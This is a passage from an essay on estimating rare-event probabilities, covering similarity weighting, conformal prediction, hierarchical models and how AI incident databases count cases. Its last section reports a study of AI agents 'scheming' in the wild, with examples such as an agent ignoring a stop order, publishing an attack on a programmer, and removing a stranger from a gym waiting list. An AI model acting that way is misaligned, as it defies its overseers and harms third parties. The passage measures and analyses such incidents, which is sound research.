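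For example, suppose that the database has ten patients. Five were frail, and three of them had complications. Five were robust, and one of them did. Mary is frail. Frailty is the only recorded characteristic, so the statistician only has to find out how much a robust patient should count towards a prediction for a frail one, and the reverse. Suppose that she tries 0.45 and removes a frail patient who had a complication. That leaves four frail patients with two complications and five robust patients with one, so the prediction is

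$$\frac{2+0.45\times 1}{4+0.45\times 5}=0.39.$$

The patient did have a complication, so the squared error is $(1-0.39)^2$, or 0.37. Repeating this for all ten patients and for different weights gives these totals:

| Weight of a patient from the other group | Total squared error | Estimate for Mary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain frequency) | 2.96 | 40% |
| about 0.45 (best fit) | 2.90 | 47% |
| 0 (frail patients only) | 3.13 | 60% |

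The best weight corresponds to a $w$ of about 0.6 for frailty. The plain frequency predicts these ten patients better than the narrow class does, because four or five patients are too few to predict from. But the totals are so close that the data are only weak evidence for 47% over 40%.

### In what sense the result is objective

Gilboa and colleagues call a probability objective if most reasonable people would agree on it. They argue that their method meets this standard because anyone who applies the same procedure to the same database gets the same number. They don't claim that the number measures something that exists independently of the records. Mary has to consult a statistician about the procedure, but she doesn't need a physician to judge which patients resemble her. An inexperienced doctor can use the result as well as an experienced one.

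They admit that different statistical choices would produce different results. They chose the distance formula above for simplicity, and one could measure the errors in another way. They consider logistic regression, the usual method in medical research, objective in the same sense. It fits a formula that turns a patient's characteristics into a probability. They prefer their own method because it extends the idea of a frequency, follows from axioms, and doesn't assume any particular relationship between the characteristics and the outcome.

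Their standard still requires a good deal of judgement. Someone has to decide which characteristics to record and which operations to include in the database before the statistician starts. If nobody recorded frailty, the statistician can't learn from the data that it matters. Doctors can probably agree on a list of characteristics for operations, and there are many patients. For most catastrophes, experts are unlikely to agree on such a list, and there are few past cases.

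### Few cases and many possible explanations

In *Second-Order Induction in Prediction Problems*, Argenziano and Gilboa (2019) asked when people with the same data would settle on the same similarity weights. They measured fit by the same method of leaving out one case at a time, and added a fixed penalty for each characteristic used, so that simpler explanations would be preferred if they fitted about as well.

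People are likely to agree when there are many cases and few characteristics. If the outcome depends only on the recorded characteristics, then with enough independent cases the best weighting will almost certainly count only the characteristics that matter. People's exact weights may differ, but their predictions will be close. Argenziano and Gilboa give the example of boiling water, where anyone can repeat the experiment and few variables besides temperature and air pressure seem worth checking.

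The paper contrasts this with predicting a revolution. Nobody can run more revolutions to get more data, and historians can always suggest another military, economic or social factor. The paper proves that if the number of characteristics grows fast enough compared with the number of cases, there will almost certainly be several best explanations that use different characteristics, and combining them won't give another best explanation. This result assumes no fixed set of characteristics determines the outcome.

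The five patients with weights from 1 to 0.1 show how this can happen. Suppose the doctor considers 32 yes-or-no characteristics that have nothing to do with complications, each as random as a coin toss. The chance that a given characteristic separates the second and fifth patients from the other three is 2/32, so on average two of the 32 will do so. Either would predict all five outcomes without error. If Mary matches the second and fifth patients on one of these two characteristics and the remaining three patients on the other, her predicted risk will be near 100% or near zero, depending on which characteristic the doctor uses.

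Even when one explanation is best, it may be hard to find. With 30 possible characteristics, there are more than a billion combinations. Argenziano and Gilboa prove that the search is NP-complete, so no known method can always finish it in a reasonable time as the number of characteristics grows.

If a record contains only one catastrophe, no events remain when the statistician leaves it out, so she predicts zero for it and the squared error is 1 whatever the weights. She can reduce the total error only by making the catastrophe count less in the predictions for the other cases. The fitting procedure therefore favours any characteristic that sets the catastrophe apart from the rest. Argenziano and Gilboa give a simpler example, with one event and one non-event, where the average squared error is 1 no matter how many characteristics one adds. They mention this as an advantage over regression,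 which could fit both cases perfectly by accident. For someone studying rare catastrophes, it also means that a single recorded catastrophe contributes nothing useful to the choice of weights.

Some later work leaves the weights to judgement but tries to make that judgement easier. *From ordinal ordering to a prior probability* (2025) describes two simple procedures for use with the model of Billot and colleagues. In one, a person places the past cases on a scale of whole numbers, and in the other they essentially only rank them. *Multiple Priors as Similarity Weighted Frequencies* (Eichberger and Guerdjikova, 2008) instead adapts the combination axiom so that a record leads to a set of probabilities rather than a single one. Similarly, a doctor who could say only that the second patient's weight lies between 0.3 and 0.8 might report a range from 19% to 35%.

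### Learning the weights breaks the axiom

Estimating the weights also undermines the main argument for using them. Suppose two hospitals each have a database like the one with ten patients. Each finds that the best weight for a robust patient is about 0.45 and estimates Mary's risk at 47%. The combined database has 20 patients, so the frail ones alone are a more reliable guide, and the best weight for a robust patient falls to about 0.16. The estimate for Mary rises to 54%, although the combination axiom requires it to stay at 47%.

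Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that the axiom justifies the formula only if the weights are fixed, so someone who learns the weights can no longer be sure that the formula makes sense. They propose updating the weights only from time to time and treating them as fixed in between, a solution they call "rather awkward". Argenziano and Gilboa likewise suggest that people predict continually but rarely revise their ideas of similarity, so that the axioms hold approximately.

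Keeping the similarity weights fixed may work for a hospital that treats patients every day. It works less well for rare events, because a single new case can change people's view of which earlier cases are relevant. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) argue in *Learning What is Similar* that precedents are important partly for this reason. For example, Soviet power crushed reform movements in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, but Poland's opposition succeeded in 1989. The plain frequency of success rose from 0 out of 2 to 1 out of 3. But if observers concluded that Soviet policy had changed and the two earlier attempts no longer counted, the frequency among relevant cases was 1 out of 1.

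### Trends

A weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest of the numbers being averaged. Gilboa and colleagues give an example with a single characteristic that takes the values 1, 2, 3 and 4. Among the many past cases at each value, the event occurred in 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% respectively. For a new case with the value 5, most people would guess 50%, but the formula can't give more than 40%, whatever the weights. It gives 33% if there are equally many cases at each value and the weight halves with each step away from the new case.

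Logistic regression would follow the trend, as would an engineer who noticed that heavier payloads made launches fail more often. Gilboa and colleagues say that their method only compares cases and never forms a theory. They would like to combine it with rules, but had not worked out how. Such a rule might be wrong outside the observed range, as the curve for war deaths was when it implied a war that would kill everyone alive. But the weighted average also assumes that a new case outside that range will be no worse than the worst group so far, which is optimistic if the hazard is growing.

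### Wars that cause other wars

Gilboa and colleagues use a war in the Middle East as an example of where their method fails. George is considering an investment that will do badly if such a war breaks out within a year. He first has to decide what counts as a case. If each year is a case, a three-year war counts three times, while two wars in the same year count once. He also has to decide how far back to look. He may learn something about geography from wars in biblical times, but less about modern armies. Similarity weights help with the second problem, since he can give the ancient wars a small weight instead of leaving them out.

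Similarity weights don't account for the effect of past wars on the chance of the next one. Generals learn from the last war, and governments may or may not have achieved their aims in it. Under the formula, each past war raises the estimate. But a war that exhausted both sides might make another less likely, and one that left the loser wanting its territory back might make another more likely. Gilboa and colleagues compare this to aiming at a moving target, because each case changes the probability to be estimated. They know of no method that gives an objective probability here.

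George might add the outcome of the last war to the list of characteristics, but to cover everything that past wars could have changed, he would need to add all their outcomes. Argenziano and Gilboa note that the number of characteristics then grows with the number of cases, so collecting more cases no longer ensures that people will agree on the weights.

Mary can mostly ignore this problem, because one patient's complication doesn't normally cause another's. Even for her, this is an assumption, because her surgeon may operate differently on her if his last operation failed and the patient sued him.

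### Independence without identical repetition

From these examples, Gilboa and colleagues conclude that an objective probability requires some form of independence, but not identical repetitions. Their method doesn't assume a single underlying probability that the frequency approaches. Each patient has a probability that depends on her own characteristics, so the patients don't have to be alike. But the combination axiom makes sense only if the cases in one database don't influence the outcomes in another, or the outcome the doctor is trying to predict.

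The independence meant here is causal, so it is compatible with de Finetti's point that past cases must be dependent *in the forecaster's beliefs* if she is to learn from them. A complication in another patient can raise the doctor's estimate of Mary's risk without making Mary's operation any more dangerous.

Similarity weighting still treats some cases as repetitions of each other, because two patients with the same recorded characteristics always get the same weight. Billot and colleagues argue similarly that if cases are not exchangeable, they must differ in some respect, and that once the database includes that respect, the order of the cases no longer matters. This works only if someone has identified and recorded the difference. If nobody recorded a rocket redesign, the weighted frequency would be misleading, just as the plain one was.

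The need for independence is harder to avoid, because weighting cases by similarity can make dependence between them a bigger problem. An engineer estimating the risk to a coastal boiling-water reactor would give a high weight to each of the three reactors that melted down at Fukushima, and so would count one tsunami three times.

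## How wrong can a weighted frequency be?

Mary's doctor estimated her risk of a complication at 35% from five past patients, whose similarity weights were 1, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. That figure could be wrong because five patients are very few, or because their risks differed from Mary's. The doctor can often reduce one of these errors by changing the weights, but this usually increases the other.

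### How many cases the weights leave

Leslie Kish, a survey statistician, gave a formula for the precision lost through unequal weights. If $s_i$ is the weight of case $i$, the *effective number of cases* is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i s_i\right)^2}{\sum_i s_i^2}.$$

For the five patients this is 2.6²/1.94, or about 3.5, so their weighted frequency is about as precise as an unweighted frequency from three or four patients.

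The formula follows from the variance of an average. Suppose the outcomes are independent and each has variance $v$. Multiplying an outcome by $s_i$ multiplies its variance by $s_i^2$, so the weighted frequency has variance $v\sum s_i^2/(\sum s_i)^2$. A plain average of $n$ cases has variance $v/n$, and the two variances are equal when $n = n_{\text{eff}}$. At a risk of 35%, the standard error is 26 percentage points with 3.5 patients and 21 points with five.

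If weights fade with age so that each year counts $\rho$ times as much as the year after it, the effective number of years, $n_{\text{eff}}$, can't exceed $(1+\rho)/(1-\rho)$, however long the record is. In the simplified moving average for reactor accidents, each year counted 10% less than the next, so even a century of records would count as only 19 equally weighted years.

A high effective number doesn't show that the cases are relevant. If the doctor had 1,000 patients who barely resembled Mary and gave each a weight of 0.01, the formula would still give 1,000, because it depends only on how evenly he spreads the weight. The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, so with equal weights Fukushima's three reactors would count as three cases.

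For rare events, even a large effective number of cases can be too small. If an event has a 0.1% chance, it takes about 4,000 effective cases to reduce the standard error to half that chance. If the event occurred in none of the cases, the estimated standard error is zero, so the forecaster needs an upper bound, such as the one given by the rule of three, to express her uncertainty.

### What unlike cases do to the estimate

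Now suppose that past patient $i$ had a probability $p_i$ of a complication, and that Mary's is $p^*$. If the doctor fixed the weights without looking at the outcomes, the expected value of his estimate is the weighted average of the $p_i$. Subtracting $p^*$ gives the expected error,

$$\frac{\sum_i s_i\,(p_i-p^*)}{\sum_i s_i},$$

and its size is at most

$$\frac{\sum_i s_i\,|p_i-p^*|}{\sum_i s_i}.$$

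So the expected error is no larger than the weighted average gap between the past patients' probabilities and Mary's. This holds even if the outcomes are dependent.

Suppose Mary's true risk is 30% and the five patients' risks were 30%, 35%, 20%, 50% and 10%, in order of weight. The weighted average gap between their risks and hers is 5.8 percentage points, but the expected error is only 0.4 points because the higher risks nearly cancel the lower ones. The doctor doesn't know the gaps and can't count on them to cancel. But if he assumes that their weighted average is at most six points, he can conclude that the differences between these patients and Mary shift his estimate by at most six points.

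For a rare event, a similar assurance is nearly worthless. Suppose that the operation kills one patient like Mary in 1,000, so that $p^*$ is 0.001, and that the average gap is at most 0.01. The expected estimate could then be as high as 0.011, which is eleven times $p^*$. A small share of unlike cases can cause an error nearly this large. If nine tenths of the weight belongs to patients with exactly Mary's risk and one tenth to emergency patients, of whom 10% die, the average gap is 0.0099 and the expected estimate is 0.0109.

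The gaps can't cancel here as they did for complications. Mary's risk is only 0.001, so no patient's risk can be more than 0.001 below hers. If the average gap is 0.01, nearly all of it comes from patients at higher risk, and the expected estimate is between nine and eleven times her actual risk. Even an average gap of 0.001 could mean that none of the past patients was at any risk, in which case the estimate would be zero.

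A limit on ratios is more useful. If every past case had between half and twice the target's probability, the expected estimate also falls within that range, however rare the event. To use this limit, a forecaster has to know that no heavily weighted case was, say, a hundred times as dangerous as the one she is forecasting. That is a claim about how the catastrophe comes about, and a short record can seldom support it.

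### Trading one error for the other

The redesigned rocket shows how the two errors combine. Suppose, as before, that the old design fails 3% of the time and the new one 1%, with 100 launches of each. The table shows what to expect when we estimate the new design's failure rate by giving each old launch less weight than a new one. The last column combines the standard deviation with the error from including old launches by taking the square root of the sum of their squares.

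| Weight of an old launch | Effective number of launches | Expected estimate | Standard deviation (points) | Overall error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.0% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.15 | 129 | 1.3% | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 180 | 1.7% | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 200 | 2.0% | 0.99 | 1.41 |

The best weight is about 0.15, but it reduces the overall error by only 6% compared with ignoring the old launches. Giving the old launches full weight doubles the effective number of launches under Kish's formula but doesn't make the estimate any steadier, because the formula assumes equal variances and the old design's results were more variable. The engineer also can't calculate the best weight, because that requires both failure rates, including the one she is trying to estimate.

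### A theorem about prediction without exchangeability

In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) proved a general result about weighting cases that may not be exchangeable. It concerns prediction sets, which are sets of outcomes meant to contain the next outcome with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Their *coverage* is the share of the time that they do contain it.

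Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the basic method for exchangeable cases. Suppose a hospital has a formula for predicting how many days patients will stay, and has tested it on 99 patients whose records were not used to build it. The hospital sorts the 99 errors by size and takes the 90th smallest. If that error is four days, the range for the next patient is the prediction plus or minus four days. When all 100 patients are exchangeable, the new patient's error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It is therefore among the 90 smallest at least 90% of the time, and the actual stay then falls within the range. This works even if the formula is poor, although the range will then be wide.

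Barber and colleagues give each past case a fixed weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, and give the new case a weight of 1. Since nobody knows the new patient's error yet, the method treats it as infinitely large. The hospital then adds up the weights, starting with the case with the smallest error, until it reaches 90% of the total. The weights of Mary's five patients add up to 2.6, and the new case brings the total to 3.6. The five patients make up only 72% of that total, so a 90% range would have to include every possible length of stay. The past cases' weights must add up to at least 9 for a finite 90% range, and at least 999 for a finite 99.9% range.

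To measure how far the cases are from being exchangeable, write $Z$ for the whole sequence of cases, including the new one, and $Z^i$ for the same sequence after past case $i$ and the new case have changed places. The *total variation distance* $d_{\text{TV}}$ between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. (It is half the variation distance in Diaconis and Freedman's bound.) The theorem implies that

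$$\text{loss of coverage}\;\le\;\frac{\sum_i w_i\,d_{\text{TV}}(Z,Z^i)}{1+\sum_i w_i}.$$

If the cases are exchangeable, swapping any two leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so every distance is zero and the weights don't reduce coverage. Otherwise, a case reduces coverage only slightly if it has a low weight or if swapping it with the new case would hardly change the joint distribution. If the cases are independent, each distance is at most twice the distance between the distributions of case $i$ and the new case. For a yes-or-no event, that distance is the gap $|p_i-p^*|$, so the bound is closely related to the one for the weighted frequency.

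Suppose conditions drift, so that a case's distance from the new one grows by at most $\epsilon$ with each step into the past. If each case counts $\rho$ times as much as the one after it, the loss is at most $2\epsilon/(1-\rho)$. With $\rho=0.99$ and a drift of 0.0001 per step, that is two percentage points. If conditions instead changed abruptly $k$ steps ago, the loss is at most $\rho^k$. For a rocket redesigned 100 launches ago, $\rho=0.99$ gives a limit of 37 percentage points, which is little help. Lowering $\rho$ to 0.9 makes the limit negligible, but the past weights then always add up to less than 9, so a 90% range is never finite.

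Barber and colleagues tested the method on 3,444 readings of electricity transfers between two Australian states. The ordinary method covered 85.2% of the outcomes, against a target of 90%, and weights that favoured recent readings raised this to 89.0%. When they put the readings in random order, the ordinary method covered 89.9%, which confirms that the shortfall came from changes over time.

They also used data from 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone to predict how the Democratic vote would change in 1,957 American counties in 2020. The weights fell exponentially with differences in population, much like those in the similarity formula of Gilboa and colleagues. They set the rate of decline so that the 1,119 counties were worth about 100 effective cases. Weighting raised the coverage of the predicted ranges from 74.3% to 82.0%, still well below the target of 90%. It did not fully correct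 for the unrepresentative counties, even with far more data than any catastrophe provides.

A forecaster learns little from the guarantee about the chance of a rare catastrophe. If that chance is 0.1%, the prediction "no catastrophe" is right 99.9% of the time. If it is 5%, the same prediction is right 95% of the time. Both meet a 90% target, so meeting the target doesn't show which chance is correct. A forecaster could aim to be wrong at most 0.1% of the time instead. But Barber and colleagues warn that the possible loss is added to the target error rate, which matters when that rate is very low. A possible loss of one percentage point would raise the limit on errors from 0.1% to 1.1%, eleven times the target.

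Nobody can measure the distances from a handful of cases either, because each case reveals only one outcome from its distribution. Barber and colleagues say that the weights should come from prior knowledge, and that rough knowledge is often enough, such as knowing that conditions change gradually. They leave open whether one could tell from a data set that its coverage will hold. Their bound also requires weights fixed in advance, so it doesn't directly apply to weights learned from the same outcomes.

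*Weighted exchangeability* gives an exact guarantee, but only if we know how the new case's distribution differs from the old one. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and others, 2019) calls cases weighted exchangeable if their joint probability is the product of one factor for each case and a term that doesn't depend on their order. The paper's main application is a population whose make-up changes while the risk for each type of person stays the same. If 20% of past patients were frail but 50% of future patients will be, a frail patient gets a weight of 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, and a robust one gets 0.5/0.8, or about 0.6. The guarantee fails if those proportions are wrong, or if frail patients have become more likely to have complications.

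### Letting the data set the amount of pooling

The engineer with two rocket designs had to choose a weight for the old launches. A *hierarchical model* instead estimates how much the groups differ, and pools them more if they differ less. Statisticians often use such models in basket trials, which test one drug on several diseases that share a genetic change. Each disease is a group, or basket, and may have only a dozen patients.

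*A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials*, by Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues (2023), sets out the standard version. If $p_k$ is the chance that a patient in basket $k$ responds to the drug, the model assumes that

$$\log\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}\sim N(\mu,\sigma^2).$$

On this logarithmic scale, the baskets' chances are draws from one bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The model treats all the patients as one group if $\sigma$ is near zero, and estimates each basket separately if $\sigma$ is very large. In between, it pulls each basket's estimate towards the common mean, and the estimates for small baskets move furthest.

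The patients no longer have to be exchangeable across baskets, but the baskets' chances have to be exchangeable with one another. Before seeing any results, the statistician must have no reason to expect a higher chance in one basket than in another. An engineer who knows that a redesign was meant to prevent failures has such a reason. With only two designs, she would also have only one difference from which to estimate $\sigma$, so her prior for $\sigma$ would largely determine the answer. Daniells and colleagues report that statisticians disagree about which prior to use, even for trials with more groups.

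They simulated trials with five baskets of 13 patients and set each method to wrongly declare the drug effective 10% of the time when it worked in no basket. The hierarchical model made this error more often when the drug worked in some baskets, because those baskets pulled up the estimates for the rest. When the drug worked in one basket, with a response rate of 45% against 15% elsewhere, the model wrongly declared it effective in 16.9% of tests on the other baskets. When it worked in two, three or four baskets, the false-positive rate ranged from 21.6% to 42.1%.

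Those response rates are far higher than the chance of any catastrophe. When events are rare, groups can look alike because nothing has happened in them. Suppose one group has a 0.1% chance per case and another has 1%, with 100 cases in each. About a third of the time, neither group will have any events, and the data will not show the tenfold difference.

### Groups that may not belong

Neuenschwander, Wandel and colleagues (2015) proposed a model for groups that might not fit the pool, in *Robust exchangeability designs for early phase clinical trials with multiple strata*. Each group is exchangeable with the others with some prior probability, often 50%, and otherwise has its own prior. The results then update that probability. In simulations by Daniells and colleagues, this mixture reduced the false-positive rate from 16.9% to 11.8% when the drug worked in one basket. The rate was still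 16.1% when the drug worked in four baskets, and they conclude that the results don't move the probability far enough from 50%.

One of the original examples was a trial of the drug imatinib in ten types of sarcoma, a kind of cancer. Rohde (2023) reproduces the data in *exnexstan*, a guide to software for fitting the model. Of 179 patients, 28 responded, but there were no responses among the 13 patients in one group or the two in another. According to Wojciekowski's *Reproducing Parts of Neuenschwander et al. (2016)*, the separate prior was centred on a response rate of about 15% but was very broad, with its middle 95% running from below 0.1% to about 98%.

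A simplified calculation shows how much we could learn from those two groups. Suppose every group in the pool has a 15% response rate, and each of the two groups starts with a 50% chance of belonging to the pool. The probability that neither of two patients responds is 72% under the pool and 59% under the separate prior, so the chance that the group belongs to the pool rises only to 55%. For no responses among 13 patients, the probabilities are 12% and 33%, and the chance falls to 27%.

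Thirteen patients are informative because the pool predicts about two responses among them. For an event with a 0.1% chance, we would need 2,000 cases to expect two events. With fewer cases, the estimated chance that a group belongs to the pool stays near the analyst's starting value, and if the group doesn't belong, its estimated risk depends mostly on the separate prior. Neuenschwander and colleagues say that choosing the priors requires a good understanding of the context.

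A group can also belong with the others in one respect but not in another. *Robust Bayesian hierarchical models for basket trials* describes a later version in which a drug's toxicity may be related across diseases while its benefits are not, or the reverse. With enough data on both, an analyst could similarly assume that two reactor designs have related rates of core melts but unrelated amounts of radiation released.

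### Pooling different kinds of accident

*Merging Expert and Empirical Data for Rare Event Frequency Estimation* (Quigley, Hardman and colleagues, 2010) presents a method designed for rare events. One of its applications is the storage of explosives. The United Kingdom mainland had 79 recorded explosives incidents from 1950 to 1997, of which 16 happened in storage, or about one every three years. With so few events spread over many types of explosive and incident, most combinations have none.

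They assume that each type of event happens at a constant rate and that the rates across types follow a gamma distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$. The average rate in the pool is then $a/b$. The analyst estimates $a$ and $b$ from the pooled record, an approach called *empirical Bayes*. If a type has occurred $n$ times in $t$ years, its estimated rate is $(a+n)/(b+t)$. This is a weighted average of the pool's average rate and the type's observed rate, $n/t$, which gets more weight as $t$ grows.

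The method's new element is a factor $h$, supplied by experts, which says how frequent each type is compared with a common standard. The estimate becomes

$$\frac{h\,(a+n)}{b+h\,t}.$$

If one type is ten times as frequent, this method counts a year of exposure to it as ten years. The redesigned rocket shows the advantage over a similarity weight. If an engineer thinks the old design failed three times as often as the new one, she can count its 100 launches as 300. Adding the new design's 100 launches gives 400 equivalent launches. With true failure rates of 3% and 1%, she can expect 4 failures among them, or 1%, which is the new design's rate. She keeps all the launches and, if the factor of three is right, removes the error from pooling launches with different failure rates.

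With few events, everything depends on that factor. Take an event type that has not occurred in 20 years, in a pool with $a=0.5$ and $b=10$ years:

| Expert's factor $h$ | Estimated frequency |
|---|---|
| 100 | once in 40 years |
| 10 | once in 42 years |
| 1 | once in 60 years |
| 0.1 | once in 240 years |
| 0.01 | once in 2,040 years |

If the right factor is 1, an expert who overestimates it a hundredfold makes the event look only 1.5 times as frequent, while one who underestimates it a hundredfold makes it look 34 times as rare. This is because 20 years without an event are evidence against a high rate but not against a low one. Quigley and colleagues found a similar asymmetry when they simulated five types of expert. Those who exaggerated the risks did nearly as well as perfectly accurate ones, while those who understated them consistently did badly. An error that multiplies every factor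 by the same amount does no harm in a large pool, since the experts only have to get the relative rates right.

The pool itself needs enough events. One of their ways to estimate $a$ and $b$ compares the spread of the counts with their average, and it works only if the counts vary more than they would by chance alone. If no event type has occurred more than once, it gives negative values for both, which are meaningless. The alternative, maximum likelihood, requires a numerical search that may not converge. None of the 16 storage incidents was major, so an analyst interested in major ones would have to pool them with other kinds of accident that have happened, and rely on experts to judge how much rarer a major storage explosion is.

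## What do AI incident databases count?

People who list AI incidents learn of most cases from news reports or social media, so they may miss incidents that never became public, such as an AI system deleting a customer's files. Historians don't have this problem with the Second World War, though they may disagree about whether it was one war or several. Before anyone can calculate a rate from a list of AI incidents, they need to know what each entry represents and how it got onto the list.

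### Four lists with different rules

Volunteers and editors build two of the main lists, the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the AIAAIC ("AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies") repository. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs the Loss of Control Observatory. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) compares the definitions used by the AIID, the AIAAIC repository and the OECD monitor.

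| List | What counts as an incident | How entries arrive |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | An alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system | Anyone can submit one, and editors review it |
| AIAAIC | A sudden event that becomes public and amounts to a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis (the list also takes controversies) | Anyone can submit one, and editors review it |
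| OECD monitor | An event in which an AI system caused harm or infringed rights (the list also takes hazards) | Software collects them from news articles |
| Loss of Control Observatory | A case with clear evidence that an AI system acted covertly or against the intentions of its users or developers | Software searches posts on X |

In May 2024, the AI Incident Database (AIID) held 657 incidents and AIAAIC, another database, held 905. According to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026), AIID held 1,200 incidents in October 2025, supported by 5,300 reports. Its editors number the entries in order, and one on its *Chatbot developers* page is number 1783. Stanford University counted 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025.

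The OECD monitor is roughly ten times as large, with about 17,629 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026, but another version of the page, with an entry two days newer, showed about 17,048. Eastern Eye reported that the Observatory recorded more than 1,600 incidents in 2026, though this may be the running total since the Observatory's data began in October 2025.

### One harm, many harms or none

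In March 2026, two delivery robots from different companies reportedly crashed into bus shelters in Chicago, two days apart. AIID has a separate entry for each crash, but a single entry for Discord's automated moderation system, which reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake. Both choices are reasonable for looking up what happened, but counting entries gives each crash the same weight as more than 8,000 mistaken bans.

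The OECD's list includes entries that involve no harm. One is a warning from China's minister of state security about AI-driven threats, and another concerns AI agents that developed opaque ways of communicating in simulated environments. A third, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), covers a news report about more than 300 incidents that the Observatory recorded in July 2026, nearly twice the number for June. The OECD lists all of these incidents as a single entry, with a summary written by software.

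AIAAIC's wider definition includes disputes about conduct. Agarwal and Nene mention its entries about Adobe training an image generator on competitors' images and about journals publishing papers with AI-written introductions. They think the journal example doesn't meet the OECD's definition of an incident.

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, also point out that AIID and AIAAIC define an incident as a single event, so they are unlikely to include gradual harms such as a slow loss of human creativity or critical thinking. When a report didn't make clear whether anyone had suffered harm, Li and colleagues assumed the worst case. For example, when a chatbot had persuaded someone to have their dog put down, they coded the incident as if the decision had been wrong. Their figures on types of harm therefore include some harms that may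 not have happened.

Serious incidents are also hard to pick out. Abraham and colleagues tried to identify them among 75 self-driving incidents in AIID, using one of its severity ratings. The rating put 72 in the two lowest classes and none in the highest, although people had died in at least two of the incidents. The rating was meant to measure effects on national security, so a fatal crash could score low. To list the incidents that caused grave physical harm, a researcher would have to read the reports and classify them again.

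### Who finds the incidents

In May 2024, seven submitters accounted for more than 70% of AIID's incidents, according to Agarwal and Nene, who counted all anonymous submissions as one submitter. Daniel Atherton alone had supplied 23%. The number of entries therefore depends on how much time a few people have and what they decide to look for.

Atherton regularly summarizes new entries. *AI Incident Roundup* for August to October 2025 covers 101 incident numbers (Atherton, 2025), and the next summary covers 108. The roundup for May to July 2026 lists 148 (Atherton, 2026). At least 15 of those concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton had searched the local press and worked backwards because of reports of AI-generated videos around an election there. He warns that such clusters partly reflect what he researched and don't measure how often harm occurred.

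Incidents can also enter a database years after they happen. In early 2026, the AI Incident Database added entries for Croatian videos from 2023 and 2024 that misused the likenesses of public figures. Abraham and colleagues found an average delay of 170 days between event and report for self-driving incidents, while the median delay for fake videos and images since 2021 was one day. Counts for the most recent months will therefore be too low, by an amount that depends on the kind of incident.

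### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The Observatory looks for cases that rarely make the news. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes its method and defines scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with those of an AI system's users or developers. The paper also includes behaviour that is only covert or only against someone's intentions, such as an agent ignoring an order to stop.

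The researchers searched X for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, used words suggesting scheming or shock, and contained an image or a link to a shared chat. They found 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model discarded about 95% of these, leaving 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored the evidence in each remaining post from 0 to 9. To score 5, a post had to include a transcript or screenshot that was easier to explain by scheming-related behaviour than by an ordinary mistake. In total, 895 posts scored at least 5, and removing duplicates left 698 incidents.

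The total depends heavily on the cut-off. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a cut-off of 6 would have left only 182. None scored 9, and the only one to score 8 involved an agent that published an attack on a programmer who had rejected its code. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say most of the harm was limited or easy to reverse, and they found no catastrophic incident. Eastern Eye reports a more recent example, in which an agent removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class so that its user could have the place.

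To check the scoring, two people and several models rated 52 posts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Claude's agreement with the people was 0.77, slightly higher than the 0.70 between the two people. But 52 posts are too few to detect a low false-alarm rate. If Claude wrongly passed only 0.2% of the 183,420 posts, about 370 of the 895 reports would be false.

The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, so more talk about the subject doesn't account for the whole increase. But several companies released new agents during those months, and nobody knows how many hours people used them. If people's readiness to post rose 1.7-fold and their use of agents rose 2.9-fold, incidents would have grown 4.9-fold without any change in the agents' behaviour. Shaffer Shane and colleagues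 say they can't separate these causes. To measure an agent's tendency to scheme, they would also need to know how often it could have schemed but didn't.

### What a count is made of

Abraham and colleagues name three things that can raise a count of incidents. They can be written as a product:

$$\text{recorded incidents}=\text{exposure}\times\text{incidents per unit of exposure}\times\text{chance of being recorded}.$$

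Suppose people use a type of agent for a million hours, it causes an incident once every 10,000 hours, and one incident in twenty gets onto a list. The list will then show five incidents. If it shows ten the next year, people may have used the agent twice as much, the agent may have become twice as dangerous, or journalists may have become twice as interested. Stanford's two annual counts differ by 55%, and a 16% rise in each of these three factors would produce that difference.

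Only the middle factor belongs in a risk estimate, and it can be divided further. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) divides the expected loss from an automated decision into the chance that the system fails, the chance that the failure leads to harm, and the average size of the harm. A bank that makes a person approve every payment might greatly reduce the chance that a failure leads to harm without changing the chance that the system fails.

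Their example also shows the problem with estimating a failure rate from a single recorded disaster. In 2012 faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes. Srivastava and Sah assume a 90% chance that a failure would cause harm and a possible loss of $500 million, and conclude that the chance of failure was 98% each time the firm installed software. But their formula requires the average loss per installation, and $440 million was the loss on the one day the software failed. The average would also include all the installations that went well, which nobody reports.

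### Self-driving cars as a test

AIID's entries on self-driving cars come from the media and can be checked against a second record. California requires every company that tests self-driving cars on public roads to report each collision within ten days and its total autonomous miles every year. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with AIID's entries. They say the two records overlap for 85 months, but the dates they state, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74.

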